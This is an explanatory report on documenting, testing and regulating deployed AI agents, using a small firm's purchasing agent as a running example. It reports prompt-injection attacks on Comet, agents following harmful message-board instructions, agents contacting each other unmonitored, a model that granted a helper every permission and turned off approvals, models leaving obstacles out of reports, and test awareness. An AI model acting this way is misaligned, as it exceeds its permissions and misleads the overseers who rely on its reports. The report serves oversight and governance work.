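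The paper is inconsistent about how many agents have their own system card. Its findings list four: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Its case study of ChatGPT Agent lists only two, omitting Codex and Claude Code without explanation. The case study may have used a stricter test, such as requiring a card devoted to one agent product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* from July 2025 would pass that test, since it starts from the product's parts: a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* is harder to classify because it is named after a model but covers the product's sandbox and network settings as well as the model's safety training.

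Four is the safer figure, because the paper and the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* both name the same four agents as the only ones, among 13 with "frontier levels of autonomy", to disclose safety tests of the agent. However, one of the four, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, does not appear under that name in the list of 30 agents on the AI Agent Index website.

### Who controls which part

The paper's three case studies help explain why the documents are uneven. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent and hosts the virtual computer where it works, so it can test nearly the whole product before release. Its card covers misuse, errors and dangerous capabilities.

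Perplexity controls the browser its Comet agent works in, but not the websites the agent visits. Once a user starts a task, Comet continues without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent has. Perplexity has published research on resisting prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety tests of Comet itself and no testing by outsiders. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to inject instructions into Comet, including one where the agent could treat a web page's content as a command.

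HubSpot shares control of its Breeze agents with OpenAI, which supplies the models, and with its customers, who decide which actions need approval. Approval is the default, although agents that start automatically can work without it. HubSpot publishes data-security certifications and reports that an outside firm tried to break into the product, but it does not give the method or the results. This information helps a customer assess the risk of data theft, but not how often an agent updates the wrong record.

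Each of the three companies has at most limited control over what happens when its agent uses an outside tool. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may give regulators and buyers false assurance, and that no single company is clearly responsible for the finished agent. The kitchen firm is in the same position as HubSpot with respect to the model, but it knows its own tools and rules better than HubSpot could know a customer's.

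### How far to trust the Index

The annotation seems careful, since a second person reviewed every entry and the reviewers disagreed on only 37 of 1,350. Completeness is the weaker point. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but by publication only 23% had replied in some form, and only 4 of 30 had offered substantive comments. The team searched in English and Mandarin, so it may have missed documents in other languages. Some developers may also have tests they show only to customers.

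The Index also leaves out agents built for a single trade, most small products, and agents that companies use only internally, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Smaller developers may disclose more or less than large ones.

The figures do not show a trend either, because the team changed the inclusion criteria and most of the fields after the previous edition, and only nine fields stayed the same. That edition, described in the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* for 2024, covered 67 systems and also found little information on risk management.

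### System cards from 2026

The largest developers have published more about agents since the Index's cut-off date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with email, a browser, project software and sales tools. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but left a safe way to finish every task. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user. The rates of unauthorised transactions were as follows.

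| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Adding the policy to the older model helped almost as much as replacing the model. A firm needs to know which column applies to its agent, and that depends on the instructions the agent's developer has written. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so the rates are too high to use as forecasts.

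The GPT-6 Astra card also gives more information about repeated attacks than the earlier card for GPT-5.2, which did not show how the success rate of prompt injection changed when attackers tried again, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. The newer card reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

To test behavior in groups of agents, OpenAI placed a model in a browsing task where it could find a message board with harmful instructions, such as to reveal private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not measure whether agents working for the same user in the same Codex installation contact each other, although it had noticed them doing so in internal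 testing.

On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. A dot has its own cloud computer and browser, does recurring work and often delegates to other agents. The appendix is close to an agent-specific system card, because OpenAI repeated several tests with the dots scaffold. In the message-board test, dots never engaged with the board, whereas the same model had done so in 27% of runs in the earlier test. OpenAI had given dots a confirmation policy that restricts contact with outside agents.

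The appendix also reports tests of long-running work. Each dot received an initial task, several related ones and a final one, all in the same persistent environment, and the limits on what it was allowed to do changed during the run. Of the runs with five intermediate tasks, 8.6% contained a moderate breach of those limits, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, compared with 19.7% of the runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches. Tests of single tasks cannot provide this kind of result, which fits the research on drift in agents with memory.

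In another test, dots each received 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. No attack succeeded in 100 runs. That is a good result, but 100 runs can't rule out a small failure rate. If 3% of runs contained a successful attack, 100 clean runs would still happen about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Human testers found some vulnerabilities in dots. OpenAI judged these vulnerabilities acceptable for release because attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

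Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model in Claude Code and on tasks where it operates a computer. The model matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 in every prompt-injection test Anthropic reports, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so the results probably overstate the risk from Claude Code as sold. They may be a poorer guide to the risk from a customer's agent, which will have different tools and may have different safeguards.

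Scaffolds can also affect capability tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's card for a later model, which teams of scientists used in a biology exercise. The teams reported significant operational problems, and Anthropic attributed these to particular products and tool use, not necessarily to the model's ability.

These improvements come from companies that already disclosed the most. Staufer and colleagues found the most thorough safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, so the new cards are poor evidence about whether the other developers in the Index have filled their gaps.

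### Agent cards, system cards and safety cases

An **agent card** is an inventory of information about a product. Entries that contain information average 14 words in the Index's cards, so a buyer can compare thirty cards in an afternoon. A card can record that a product asks for approval before payments, but it does not show how well the approval step works.

An **agent-specific system card** adds results from tests of the assembled agent. Staufer and colleagues want developers to publish these cards, along with documentation of sandboxes and policies on how their agents behave on the web. They take the empty fields as a sign that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to require a set structure. A system card costs much more to produce than an inventory, and its results apply only to the configuration the developer tested.

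A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Staufer and colleagues include it in a list of existing ways to document AI. For the purchasing agent, the firm might start with the claim that the agent cannot spend more than €500 without the manager's approval, and support it like this:

1. The payment tool blocks any payment above €500 that lacks an approval. The developer can show this by trying to make one.
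2. The agent has no other way to pay. The developer checks its permissions and discovers that the browser has a saved card for one supplier's website, so this step fails until he removes the card.
3. Approval always comes from the manager. The developer reads the scaffold's code to make sure that it does not send an automatic "please continue" when she fails to answer.

Even with all three steps in place, the claim is false, because the agent could still make several payments below the limit. The firm must either add a daily limit or narrow the claim to single payments. An inventory that listed "human approval above €500" would have looked satisfactory despite this gap. The weakness of a safety case is that its author chooses the claims, so a firm that never thought about injected bank details would not write an argument about them.

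A firm of thirty people could reasonably publish just a one-page agent card, a record of tests on its own orders and a safety case for payments. A company that sells the same agent to thousands of customers has less excuse for not publishing a full system card.

### When to update a report

Developers should update an agent's report when the agent changes. The GPT-6 Astra card has a public change log, with six entries in the first four weeks. One corrected health results that had come from a misconfigured test. Another added an appendix with new tests for dots, a new product that uses the same model. State laws let the company define when a model is "substantially modified". The appendix shows that reporting on a new scaffold is practical, at least for a company of OpenAI's size.

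For the purchasing agent, the firm would need an update after a change to any of these:

- the model or its version
- the tools, or the agent's permissions on them
- the memory system (but not each new price in it)
- the approval rules
- the kinds of outside agent that can send it messages

A new model can have better scores and still behave worse in a way that matters to the user. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. If the kitchen firm switched to one of them, the manager might read that the hinges will arrive on Thursday and not learn that the supplier is still waiting for a deposit.

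A model can also change while its name stays the same, so the firm should record the version and date as well as the name. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. The 2024 Index listed different releases and configurations of an agent as one entry, which kept the list short but would hide such changes.

Agents can alter permissions too. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Astra would handle 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, and 34 runs were flagged for serious misbehaviour. In one, a user had asked for an hourly helper to watch for failing code checks. The model gave the helper access to every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. An agent card based on the user's original request would have misstated the helper's permissions from the first hour.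 Developers should fill in the permissions section from the live settings, preferably with a script that compares them with the last published version.

### A model report and an agent report compared

In the table below, the middle column describes a good model report from 2026. The right column shows how the kitchen firm might complete a report on its agent, with some invented details.

| Subject | Model report | Report on the purchasing agent |
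|---|---|---|
| Identity | The model's name and release date | Versions of the model, scaffold and standing instructions, with the date each last changed |
| Purpose | General uses and restrictions | Ordering kitchen fittings; no contracts and no purchases on credit |
| Tools | Tools the developer connected for its tests | Mailbox (read and send), browser (no saved cards), payment tool (approved suppliers only) |
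| Approval | Results with the developer's own confirmation policy | The manager approves payments above €500, daily totals above €1,000 and any new bank account; no answer means no |
| Memory | Results from long or linked tasks | Prices, delivery times, account numbers and preferences; records expire after a year; weekly copies allow the firm to restore an earlier state |
| Other agents | Results with simulated agents | Suppliers' sales agents can make offers but cannot change payment details |
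| Test results | Error rates in simulated workplaces | Errors in 300 trial orders, including settled invoices and emails with planted instructions |
| Oversight | Monitoring that the developer runs | The manager reads a daily log and can switch the agent off; the developer then deals with open orders |
| Known failures | Weaknesses the developer found before release | The agent paid a settled €340 bill twice in March; the payment tool now checks invoice numbers |

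The firm's developer already has most of the facts in the right-hand column or could find them in the settings. Running the trial orders would take the most work. If all 300 went well, the firm could be fairly confident that the error rate on similar orders was below 1%, since a true rate of 1% would produce 300 clean orders only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). With 100 clean orders, it could be equally confident only that the rate was below about 3%. The firm would need to reset the agent's memory between trials, or errors in one order could affect the next.

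### Objections to agent reports

Companies may regard their standing instructions and scaffold designs as trade secrets. That is a fair reason to withhold the exact text, which may have taken months to refine, but not a list of permissions or a failure rate, since neither would let a competitor copy the product. Secrecy also cannot explain some of the gaps in the Index. Alibaba's MobileAgent and n8n's agent builder both have open-source frameworks, yet they were among four agents for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way for a user to stop a run. If some material really is sensitive, a company can give the full report to customers or a regulator and publish a shorter one.

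The worry about **helping attackers** is stronger. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on the safeguards for dots, because the full version contains information that attackers could use. Small firms face the same risk. If the kitchen firm published its €500 limit, a fraudster would know to send a fake invoice for €490. The manager, the firm's insurer and perhaps an auditor need that number, but the firm could tell the public only that larger payments require approval. Publishing failure rates is less risky than publishing the methods behind them, although an attacker could use even a rate to choose which product to try first.

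Critics could also dismiss agent reports as paperwork without verification. The Index gives this criticism some support, because it largely accepted developers' documents without checking their claims and has no data on whether better-documented agents cause less harm. Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, was also one of eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. That could be because researchers examine well-known products more closely, but it does show that complete documentation doesn't guarantee a safe product.

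Outside testing would help, but sometimes only a little. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. In 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, the model expressed awareness that it was being tested, so Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way. Some facts about an agent are much easier to check than its general disposition. An auditor can compare the reported permissions with the live settings, try to send an unapproved payment of €501, and check twenty orders in the log for the manager approvals described in the report. Reports would be more useful if they put such easily checked statements first.

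The last objection is that **builders cannot see inside the model**. The kitchen firm doesn't know how the AI company trained the model or why it misreads some invoices, and the firm shouldn't be expected to explain either. But it can describe everything it added and count the errors in its own trials. It would have to rely on the model's developer for the rest, so developers should state the tools, instructions and safeguards behind each published score. OpenAI's two sets of figures for the confirmation policy are a good example, because a builder can see from them roughly how much such a policy helps before writing one.

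Dividing the work this way is easier because nearly all the agents in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so better test reports from three companies would help most builders. It is harder for the nine agents that let users choose between model providers, because their builders would have to test each model they offer or say which ones they have not tested.

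## Which laws apply to an agent once it is deployed?

The European Union has the most developed law on finished AI systems, although its AI Act never uses the word "agent". According to Conventus Law, the European Commission considered adding the concept through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, but decided against it. The Commission believes the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model already cover agents. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, took the same position in April 2026, while the AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

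The legal requirements for an agent depend on what it is used for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* compares an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. The two may share a design and even a model, but the first is subject to the EU AI Act's strictest requirements for AI systems, while the second is subject to little more than a disclosure requirement. The paper advises companies to start by listing everything the agent does, the data and systems it touches, and the people it affects.

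### Provider and deployer

A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally under its own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain "authority" as responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used, with or without technical control. They also count an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider.

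On that reading, the kitchen firm is both provider and deployer of its purchasing agent, even though it sells only kitchens and did not train the model. The office manager is neither, because she works under the firm's instructions. The AI company is the provider of the model, but the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which works on open standards for agents, points out that the company's compliance work does not cover the firm's agent.

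If the firm had subscribed to a finished agent and connected it unmodified, the vendor would be the provider and the firm only a deployer. If the firm had altered a vendor's system, for instance with new training data, and used it under its own name, the firm would be the provider of a new system. These examples do not establish whether HubSpot's customers, who build agents from templates and add their own instructions, are providers or deployers.

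The threshold for becoming a provider of the *model* is much higher, and a kitchen firm will not come close to it. Under separate, non-binding Commission guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose AI model becomes a model provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

### Prohibited manipulation

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices. For agents, the European Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and says developers may have to build in safeguards against both practices.

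Safeguards matter here because an agent chooses how to pursue its goal. Suppose a company tells its sales agent to sell as many service contracts as possible, and the agent finds that confused elderly customers sign up after a fourth phone call. Nobody told it to exploit them, but the company could still have broken the law if the customers suffered significant harm. The purchasing agent deals with suppliers about hinges, so it is unlikely to come close to violating either ban.

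### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission approved its guidelines on this duty in July 2026, and they appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

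Under the guidelines, an agent that makes bookings, writes letters, negotiates or buys things must disclose both that it is AI and the person it is acting for. Jones Walker calls the second requirement more an accountability rule than a transparency rule, because someone who negotiates with software mainly needs to know who will be bound by the result.

The European Commission excludes "backend machine-to-machine calls" between AI systems, including agents, from the notice duty if nobody intends the output to reach a person. The exclusion does not cover an agent that works through other agents that talk to people. If a provider cannot reliably tell in advance whether its agent will interact with a person, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely, including when the person represents a company.

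Commenting on the draft guidelines, Conventus Law said this extends disclosure from cases where interaction is certain to cases where it is plausible, which it considered a meaningful expansion for agents that browse, schedule or contact strangers. A provider could argue that the Commission has gone beyond the Act, since Article 50(1) requires people to be told that they are dealing with AI and does not mention the agent's principal. That argument might succeed in court, but adding a sentence to its emails would cost a small firm far less than litigation.

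The purchasing agent should state from its first message that it is an AI agent ordering for the kitchen firm, because a supplier's clerk may open any of its emails. Signing as "your purchasing assistant" would not be enough, since the guidelines list references to an "assistant" among the insufficient notices. Messages to a supplier's AI sales agent could omit the notice if no person is meant to read them, but the firm cannot see whether the supplier passes them to a clerk, so it would be simpler to include the notice in every message.

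Under the guidelines, agents should also identify themselves to the people who instruct them, at each new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation. The guidelines mention cases where the agent has relied on another AI system's output. When the purchasing agent asks the manager to approve a €620 order, it would be sensible to mention that the price came from a supplier's agent.

Other duties can apply even when the notice duty does not. AAIF notes that an agent that talks only to machines may still be high-risk, process personal data or generate content that needs marking. The marking duty, in Article 50(2), requires providers to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable by machine, with some exceptions, such as for standard editing. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The purchasing agent writes its own emails,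 so the kitchen firm may have this duty too. The Commission encourages model providers to build marking into their models, which would spare firms like this one from developing it themselves.

Free, open-source systems are exempt from much of the Act but not from Article 50. A provider of an open-source assistant such as OpenClaw would therefore have to comply with Article 50. Someone who publishes a free payment tool for agents would not, as long as the tool is not itself an AI system. The Act also excludes testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

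Penalties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but Jones Walker doubts that disclosure will work, because fraudsters are the least likely to label anything. The firm also cites research on misinformation warnings, which found that labelling some false content can make unlabelled content seem more credible. If the same applies to agents, a clerk used to honest notices might assume that an email without one comes from a person. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody appears to have tested it with agents.

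### When an agent is high-risk

The Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

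Whether an agent is high-risk depends on the job it is given, not on the power of its model or the size of its bank balance. The kitchen firm could change its agent's classification in an afternoon by giving it a different job.

| Job that the firm gives the agent | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Exchanging stock figures with suppliers' software, with no person meant to read them | No notice duty |
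| Ordering hinges by email | Notice duty since August 2026; not high-risk |
| Ranking applicants for a job as a fitter | High-risk; duties from December 2027 |
| Monitoring and evaluating the fitters' performance | High-risk; duties from December 2027 |
| Scoring private customers who want to pay in instalments | High-risk; duties from December 2027 |
| Controlling the emergency stop on a saw that needs outside assessment | High-risk; duties from August 2028 |

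A provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, govern its data, and make it log its activity automatically. The provider must also provide for human oversight, show adequate accuracy and security, assess the system against the Act's requirements, and monitor it after release. A deployer must generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties apply to the assembled system, so a provider could not meet them with the model's test results alone.

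Deployers can take on a provider's duties by accident. A firm that buys a purchasing agent and then uses it to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the system's purpose. Companies that sell general agent platforms cannot predict how customers will use them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says these companies can either rule out high-risk uses in both the contract and the software, or design the whole platform to the strictest standard they can foresee needing.

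For an agent that only orders hinges, the Act requires little beyond notices. The paper found no other EU product law that would fill the gap. The General Product Safety Regulation probably does not cover software sold without a physical product. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software on the EU market, but its rules concern security against attackers, not harm from normal operation, and it may not cover an agent offered purely as a web service. No general EU rule requires the firm to show in advance that its agent won't pay the same €340 bill twice.

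### Where compliance is hardest

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that agents strain several of the high-risk requirements, including security. As with the €500 limit, the provider has to build the restriction into the agent's tools, not just instruct the model. For example, an agent that summarises email should have a connection that can read messages but not send or delete them.

The paper applies the same reasoning to human oversight. Training may have rewarded a model for evading its monitors, so the provider cannot rely on instructions to keep it under supervision. If an action cannot be undone and the remaining risk is unacceptable, a person must be able to stop it beforehand, because reading the log later is not enough. The paper also cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that human overseers can become a "liability sponge" and take the blame for failures they could not realistically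 have prevented. This could easily happen to an office manager who approves 60 payments in a morning.

The hardest requirement concerns change. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A high-risk system that has changed in this way needs a new assessment. The paper describes three cases:

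- An agent picks tools from a documented list or looks up stored documents. This is not a modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- An agent's weights keep changing as it learns from use. This may be a modification unless the original assessment covered it.
- An agent's behaviour drifts in unplanned ways, through its memory or through new combinations of tools. Here the provider may not be able to tell whether the agent still matches its assessment.

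EU product law treats changes to a product as separate events, such as software updates. An agent with persistent memory can change a little in every session, so there may be no single event to assess. The paper concludes that current law bars companies from putting a high-risk agent with untraceable drift on the EU market.

The last part is out of date. When the paper appeared in April 2026, companies still expected the high-risk duties to apply that August, but the Omnibus has since postponed them. The conclusion also depends heavily on the word "untraceable". A provider that planned for its agent's memory to grow, tested the agent at several memory lengths and kept dated copies could argue that the changes were foreseen and remained within the assessment. The frozen-memory tests that Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran would supply some of the evidence.

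The European Commission and the law firm Steptoe express less concern than the paper does. Both consider agents already covered by existing law, but neither explains how a provider would prove that a changing agent still complies. The paper makes a good case that this proof will be difficult and expensive to produce, but a weaker one that the law bars such agents altogether.

### Which authority supervises the agent

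Which laws apply to a deployed agent depends on who made its model. Article 75 of the *EU AI Act* originally gave the AI Office power to supervise an AI system if the same provider developed both the system and its general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. The Digital Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to companies in the same corporate group, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the change to 2 August 2026. Exceptions include certain high-risk uses, regulated products, law enforcement and some financial institutions.

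OpenAI makes both ChatGPT Agent and the model it runs on, so the AI Office should supervise ChatGPT Agent in the EU. The kitchen firm built its agent on another company's model, so the national authority that enforces the Act where the firm operates supervises the agent, and the AI Office supervises the model. The same division applies to HubSpot's Breeze agents, because they run on OpenAI's models.

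This arrangement suits the largest developers' own agents, since a single office can examine the model, the scaffold and how they work together. For most other agents, the national authority would have to ask the AI Office or the model's provider for information about the model. If the purchasing agent misread an invoice, the firm, the AI company and two regulators might each have only part of the information needed to explain the error.

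### Personal data

An agent that reads email will almost always handle personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the agent is high-risk. The most detailed official advice is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page document from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD.

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. The kitchen firm is the controller for its purchasing agent, and it cannot pass that responsibility to the software. The AEPD suggests working out each outside company's role by asking what that role would have been if a person had done the agent's job.

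| What the agent does | The other company's role |
|---|---|
| Looks up a hinge price without identifying any person | None under the GDPR |
| Sends a clerk's email to the AI company's model for a reply | Processor |
| Gives a customer's details to an insurer so that it can handle a claim | Usually a separate controller |
| Runs entirely as a vendor's service | The vendor is a processor |

Some of the AEPD's concerns are particular to agents. An agent might accept a website's terms or consent to new uses of someone's data, either by mistake or because of an attack. An AI company might retrain its models on what the agent sends, which is a new purpose that needs its own justification. The agent's memory and logs may hold details of people who had nothing to do with the original task. The firm must still be able to find and erase a person's data on request, and the AEPD says it must design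 the memory to allow this.

The guidance also gives an example of collecting less data. To check whether an employee is on an event's guest list, an agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. A human assistant has the same choice, and in both cases how much data is collected depends on the instructions.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. The AEPD stresses that not all automation falls under the article. An agent that sends employees summaries of events they might like is not making such a decision, and neither is one that orders hinges. Rejecting a job applicant without human involvement very probably would fall under it.

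The AEPD also adopts the security rule that Willison and Meta developed, which it calls the "rule of 2", as a data protection test. The purchasing agent reads strangers' emails and pays bills below €500 unsupervised, so it would break the rule if its records contained sensitive data.

*AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, takes the guidance to mean that adding an agent will often change how data is processed, which requires a new compliance review. The AEPD itself says the processing may stay the same, for example if an agent takes over an administrator's travel bookings and uses the same services. It adds that an agent can even reduce how much websites track employees. Osborne Clarke's reading seems safer for an agent with persistent memory and an outside model.

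The GDPR also comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a report on an ordinary agent. Controllers must generally keep a record of their data processing, and the AEPD wants them to update it when an agent takes over a task. The update may need to cover new recipients, types of data, retention periods and security measures, which overlaps considerably with the agent cards in the Index. But the record is internal, and the GDPR does not require it to include the €500 limit or how often the agent orders the wrong hinges.

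### Liability for defective agents

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes effect in late 2026 and covers software, including AI. It makes producers strictly liable for damage from defective products, so an injured person does not have to prove negligence. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a breach of the AI Act's accuracy requirements would probably be strong evidence of a defect, although those requirements apply only to high-risk systems.

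The paper's example is an agent whose outdated data leads a client to sell investments at a loss. This example is doubtful because the Directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but does not list purely financial loss. For the same reason, the kitchen firm could not use the Directive to recover a duplicate payment of €340. The firm would have to rely on its contracts with the supplier and the AI company, or on its insurance. The paper reports that traditional insurers are using broad exclusions to stop covering AI risks, so the firm should read its policy before it raises the approval limit.

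### The United States

No general federal statute in the United States sets duties specifically for AI agents, so the laws that apply to them are mostly older ones. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and it applies equally whether a company misleads customers through software or through its sales staff. Fraud is harder to prove because the claimant normally has to show that someone knew a statement was false. If an agent generated the statement and nobody at the company read it, there may be nobody who knew it was false.

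Agency law determines when one person's actions bind another, so it applies imperfectly to software, which is not a person. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, partly addresses this by providing that the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms. An American kitchen firm would therefore probably have to pay for hinges that its agent ordered. The firm's liability is less clear if the agent exceeded its spending limit or followed an instruction that a stranger had planted in an email.

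States are adding disclosure rules. Jones Walker mentions California's AI Transparency Act and a New York law on synthetic performers in advertising, but both concern AI-generated content, not an agent's actions. American law generally deals with an agent's mistakes after someone suffers a loss and complains. This leaves companies free to experiment. It also means that a supplier's clerk in Ohio may have no right to know that the buyer is software.

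A clerk in the EU may have that right even if the buyer's agent comes from an American company. The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU if people use their system's output there. The European Commission makes an exception for systems that are not on the EU market and reach it only through incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use. An American hinge maker that uses its sales agent to seek European customers could not claim that exception.

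## What standards have been written for organisations that deploy agents?

The law gives the kitchen firm little instruction on how to run its purchasing agent well, so the firm has to rely on voluntary guidance, most of it less than a year old. Strictly speaking, a standard is a specification that a recognised body has agreed through a formal process, often over several years. Most of the guidance on agents is less formal, and some of what governments have announced does not exist yet.

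### Singapore's framework

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, describes the framework as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It creates no legal duties, and the law firm CMS calls it a "best-practice guide" in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June. The new version added coverage of risks from groups of agents and many of the case studies.

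The framework has four parts: bounding the risks, making humans accountable, applying technical controls and enabling users.

Bounding the risks starts with deciding whether to use an agent at all, because a fixed script suits some jobs better. IMDA lists factors that make a mistake more serious, such as access to sensitive data, permission to change records, and actions that are hard to undo. It also lists factors that make a mistake more likely, including a complicated task, freedom to choose the steps, and exposure to outside systems. The purchasing agent's job is fairly simple, but its orders can create contracts and it reads messages from strangers. On IMDA's advice, the firm would give the agent only the tools it needs, write a procedure for it, and prepare a way to take it offline.

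In one of the case studies, Dayos, an automation company, turned these factors into working rules when it replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent that handles staff requests. Before launch, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the request types into three tiers. The last column of the table shows how the kitchen firm might use the same tiers.

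| Tier | Dayos's requests | Who acts | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, such as password resets and access requests | The agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks | Comparing prices |
| 2 | 30%, such as failed connections between systems | The agent finds the likely cause and an engineer approves the repair | Placing a large order |
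| 3 | 10%, such as security changes | People only | Changing a supplier's bank details |

Dayos says the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rates, so the case study shows that the tiers are workable but not that Dayos put each request in the right tier. Access requests do not seem to belong in tier 1, where Dayos treats every action as reversible. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent should not have granted, but somebody may have read the files by then.

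To keep humans accountable, IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among leaders who decide what agents may do, product teams that build and test them, security staff, and users who report faults. The kitchen firm's only developer would have to both build the agent and secure it, so nobody else would check the work unless the firm paid an outsider. IMDA also tells organisations to set out vendors' obligations on security, performance and data protection in contracts. If a vendor cannot provide basic features such as a log of tool calls, the organisation should consider another product or give the agent a smaller job.

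IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and its examples of irreversible actions include sending messages and making payments. Applied strictly, this would require the manager to approve every email and every €340 order. But IMDA also warns that people stop paying attention to requests when they see too many, and it accepts rules based on the size of a payment. Its advice on unanswered requests is more useful to the firm: the system should refuse the action if the human supervisor cannot be reached. The scaffold in AISI's simulation did the opposite and instructed GPT-6 Astra to proceed using its best judgement.

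Approval can also fail while appearing to work. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. These figures can be ambiguous: a manager who never rejects a payment may be careless, or the agent may be making no mistakes. The firm could find out which by occasionally adding a false invoice to the manager's queue.

### Controls on tools, memory and groups of agents

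IMDA prefers to restrict agents through software rather than through instructions in a prompt. Its sample controls for tools include strict input formats, a list of approved MCP servers, and no write access to sensitive databases unless the job strictly requires it. Agents that work together should exchange structured messages instead of free text, which leaves less room for stray instructions.

IMDA's sample list of controls has entries for planning, tools, protocols and interactions between agents, but none for memory. Its only control on memory limits what agents share, although IMDA refers readers to other documents for fuller lists. The sample list does not include expiry dates, dated copies or tests at several memory lengths, so a firm could apply every control on it and still leave a wrong account number in its agent's memory for years.

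IMDA recommends testing an agent's whole workflow before launch, including whether it calls the right tools in the right order and how it handles errors. It also recommends repeating tests, since the same request can produce different results, and testing agents individually and together. In one case study, the consultancy Knovel tested whether a property company's agents would leak data between departments. It logged in through seven user accounts with different access rights and asked indirect questions about four areas of the business, then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. A small firm could run a similar test on an agent that several employees share.

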